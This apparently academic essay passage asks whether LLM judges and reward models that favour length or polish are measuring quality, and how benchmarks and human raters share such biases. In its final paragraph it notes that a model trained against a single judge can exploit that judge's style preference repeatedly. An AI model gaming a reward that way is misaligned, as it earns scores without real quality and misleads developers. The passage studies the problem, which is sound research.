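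Mendelovici's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012) objects that theories like Dretske's have difficulty with states that are wrong in the same way every time. The surface judge's verdicts on sound but rough arguments would be an example. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that philosophers have not satisfactorily settled which cause a state represents. But an experimenter can find out what changes a judge's verdict without settling what the verdict means.

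### Whether style is part of quality

A feature that is only a correlate under one criterion can be part of the object under another. Polish, for example, is irrelevant to an essay's soundness but matters to how pleasant it is to read. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative.

For school mathematics, Fein and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by aiming for rewards that don't change with length when correctness stays the same. Rewards could still correlate with length overall if correct answers tended to be longer. This target suits tasks where only correctness matters. It would be too strict for a short story, where changing the style can change the quality. Even in a story, style isn't all that matters, as the high ratings for near-meaningless prose showed.

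When both content and style count, the criterion can specify their weights. If a marking scheme gives eight points for reasoning and two for prose, polishing an argument should raise its mark by at most two points. A judge that adds five points for polish gives style too much weight. A request for a score of "overall quality" sets no such limit, so an experimenter can measure the effect of polish but cannot say whether it is excessive.

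Benchmarks can also favour a particular style. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the effect of length from 33 reward models' scores raised their average on RewardBench by 3.11 points. The right response on RewardBench is more often the shorter one, so this correction would raise the benchmark scores of reward models that favoured length even if they became no better at recognising quality. The same correction might lower their scores on a benchmark whose better responses are usually longer.

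Asking people does not settle the dispute, because they may be swayed by the same features. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states, citing earlier work, that both human annotators and reward models prefer longer responses even after controlling for quality.

A developer deciding whether to replace human raters with a judge needs to know which responds better to the object, even if both are imperfect. A judge that relies partly on polish may still be the better choice. But human raters differ in how much they rely on polish, so a writer who does badly with one may do well with another. A single judge applies the same preference to every text, and a model trained against it can exploit that preference repeatedly. A fair comparison would give human raters and judges the same edited texts, one at a time, under the same criterion.
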